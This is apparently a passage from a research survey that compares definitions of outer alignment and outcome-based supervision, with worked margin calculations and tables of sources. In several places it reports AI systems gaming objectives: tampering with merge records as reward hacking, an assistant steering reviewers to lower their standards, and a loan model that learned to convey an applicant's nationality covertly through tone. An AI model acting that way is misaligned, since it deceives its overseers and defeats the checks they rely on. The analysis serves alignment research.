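**The standard.** Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people have to fix the standard in advance, because if they decide what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended. Judging a system by its consequences also leaves open how long to wait. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its action might have seemed aligned at the time but would become misaligned in retrospect if transformers later did severe harm. A definition can avoid this by counting only consequences that people could have foreseen when they set the objective, much as negligence law does.

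Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a related problem with their own formula. Self-driving cars might do everything their designers want and still put so many drivers out of work that social unrest follows. The reward function would then fail the test, although any technology can have such effects. They therefore propose judging behaviour in a simulator that leaves out wider effects on society. This makes the test more specific to AI, but a system can pass it and still do foreseeable harm outside the simulator.

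The standard can also consist of many separate requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives each requirement its own loss function, distribution of situations and highest acceptable loss. The aim is to minimise the chance that a system violates a requirement drawn at random. Doing better than necessary on one requirement cannot make up for failing another, so a requirement to respect reviewers' privacy would exclude Intrusive however useful its patches were. A "mis-alignment gap" measures how much worse a system does on the full range of requirements than on those used in training. Someone still has to choose requirements that represent what people want, though Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name machine-checked proof as an exception.

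A precise definition of outer alignment would have to state which situations it covers. Hubinger's 2020 overview of safety proposals suggested an option other than training or deployment. For a plan in which one model learns a reward function and another acts on it, he wrote that outer alignment would depend on whether the learned reward is eventually correct in the situations that the acting model believes are familiar. The acting model's beliefs would then help determine which situations count.

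A definition has to state whether a merge record that has been tampered with counts as a merge. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking in which the recorded reward is the proxy.

The choice is harder when the system is still learning what to pursue. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two desirable properties of a learning process. The process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it consists of learning facts about the environment. If an assistant learned its reviewers' preferences while persuading them to lower their standards, its learning process would be riggable. A definition of outer alignment would have to specify whether the reviewers' old or new preferences count.

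### The margin in the running example

Averaged equally over training and deployment, Q gives 0.9 to Useful, 0.6 to Weak and 0.5 to Pressuring. The near-optimal set therefore grows as follows:

| Permitted shortfall ε | Near-optimal policies under Q |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Useful |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.4 | Useful and Weak |
| 0.4 or more | Useful, Weak and Pressuring |

Even if a definition requires every near-optimal policy to be good, Q satisfies it for any shortfall below 0.4, because Useful and Weak are both acceptable. M doesn't satisfy it even with no shortfall, because its best policy, Pressuring, is unacceptable.

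The margin depends on the other choices. If deployment makes up a share w of the situations, Pressuring falls short of Useful by 0.8w, so the margin is 0.8 if only deployment counts, 0.008 if deployment is 1 per cent of the situations, and zero if only training counts. It is also zero if Π includes Intrusive, which ties with Useful.

Widening the margin makes the test stricter if all near-optimal policies must be good, but easier if only one must be. For example, M fails both tests at ε = 0 but passes the easier one at ε = 0.05, because Useful's average of 0.9 is then close enough to Pressuring's 0.95 to count as near-optimal. If most near-optimal policies must be good, the result depends on the weights. At ε = 0.4, Q would pass a test with c = 0.95 if training had only a 1 per cent chance of finding Pressuring.

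Policies that randomize their behavior cause a further problem. An assistant that behaves like Pressuring with probability p and otherwise like Useful has an average under Q only 0.4p below the best. For any positive ε, some assistant of this kind therefore scores within ε of the best. If acceptable policies must never misbehave, Q then has no margin.

The formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solves this by allowing a small chance, δ, of misbehaviour. Q passes if ε is at most 0.4δ. If people accept a 1 per cent chance that the assistant behaves like Pressuring, training must come within 0.004 of the optimum, which is a hundredth of the margin in the table.

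Developers can test a single trained policy against such a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a person finds 300 randomly chosen simulated runs acceptable, developers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of all runs are acceptable. The test assumes the person can always recognise an unacceptable run. They give the example of a chatbot that keeps people happy by slowly making them less intelligent, which an observer might never notice. The test also covers only the policy that training found, not the objective's other near-optimal policies.

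### A general form for outcome-based supervision

A similar synthesis is possible for outcome-based supervision. If a system produces a series of units, such as steps or actions, the feedback on unit i and the credit that training gives it are

vᵢ = V(xᵢ, oᵢ)

creditᵢ = vᵢ + γvᵢ₊₁ + … + γʰvᵢ₊ₕ

Here xᵢ is the unit, oᵢ is whatever else the judge may observe, V is the rule that turns these into a score, h is the number of later scores that count towards the unit, and γ sets how much they count. A definition has to specify four things: the unit, what the judge observes, whether the scores come from later results, and how far back a reward counts.

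The reach of the reward depends on what counts as a unit. If the unit is the complete solution, a score for that solution has h = 0, even though it reinforces every word. If each step is a unit, the same score reaches back to the first step. Researchers who worry about consequences in the world need not object to this, because a model that is only writing out a solution does not affect the world between steps.

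The information a judge observes is also separate from the source of its scores. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-supervised reward model received only the solution so far, but its scores still derived from final answers.

The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that scoring a step by its results can undo the benefit of rewarding each step separately. They gave separate rewards for rewriting an application and deciding on it, but scored each rewritten application by having a frozen model make the decision and checking the result. The model in training then learned to convey the applicant's nationality, which it was supposed to leave out, through the tone of the rewritten application.

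In the sense that matters for safety, an action's credit can depend on outcomes in three ways: the judge sees what happened after the action, the scoring rule is derived from later results, or later scores count towards the action's credit.

### Placing the definitions

A single definition of outer alignment would have drawbacks for some users. Hubinger's test covers every possible model, so it stays valid as training methods change, but almost any practical objective fails it. A test relative to a base policy is easier to pass and comes with a guarantee, but a harmful system may pass it because the previous one was worse. Engineers choosing a loss function may care most about the model they will get, as Autor and colleagues do, but they can find out what that model is like only by training it.

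The table below has no column for two of the seven choices because nearly all the authors leave them unstated. One is which version of the objective is meant. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 phrase "specified loss function" suggests the objective as written. The other is how tampering counts, which only Skalse and colleagues specify.

| Definition | Standard | Situations | Policies | What must be good | Margin |
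|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | The programmers' intended goal | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Hubinger, November 2020 | People's judgement of actions | All data the model meets | All functions | Every optimum | None |
| Wentworth | Unstated | Training | Unstated | Every optimum | None |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | A verifier, with tolerance δ | Whatever follows from the policy | A chosen class | Every near-optimum | ε |
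| Skalse and colleagues | A true reward | One environment | A chosen set | The ranking of every pair | None |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The base policy's true reward | One environment | All | Every optimum | None |
| Autor and colleagues, external | The highest expected utility | One data distribution | The model that training produces | That model | None |
| Cross and colleagues, not catastrophic | Human value above η | All states of the world | All optimisers | At least one optimum | None |

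The last row requires only one good optimum because Cross and colleagues call a function catastrophic only if every optimiser that pursues it ends badly. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if even one of its optima is bad. An objective with both a good and a terrible optimal policy can therefore be hackable but not catastrophic.

A single definition of outcome-based supervision would also leave some researchers without a term they need. If the term covered all three ways credit can depend on outcomes, it would include human step labels whenever training sums them. Researchers studying reasoning models could then no longer use it to distinguish those labels from a check of the final answer. If it meant one score per solution, safety researchers would have to call feedback process-based even when it rewards each action for the merge it led to. The next table shows what makes feedback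 outcome-based according to each source. For Byrnes and for Farquhar and colleagues, meeting the condition in any one of the last three columns is enough.

| Source | Unit judged | What the judge observes | Scores come from later results | How far reward travels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | The final result | Unstated | Yes | Through every part of the system |
| Uesato and colleagues | The final result, or a step rated by how things turned out | Unstated | Yes | Unstated |
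| Lightman and colleagues | The whole solution | The final answer or every step | In one of two baselines | Unstated |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The whole solution | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Jia and colleagues | The whole attempt | The total reward | Unstated | Through the whole attempt |
| Byrnes | Unstated | What the action led to | Yes | Past an action in the real world |
| Farquhar and colleagues | One action | What the action led to | Yes | Past the current step |
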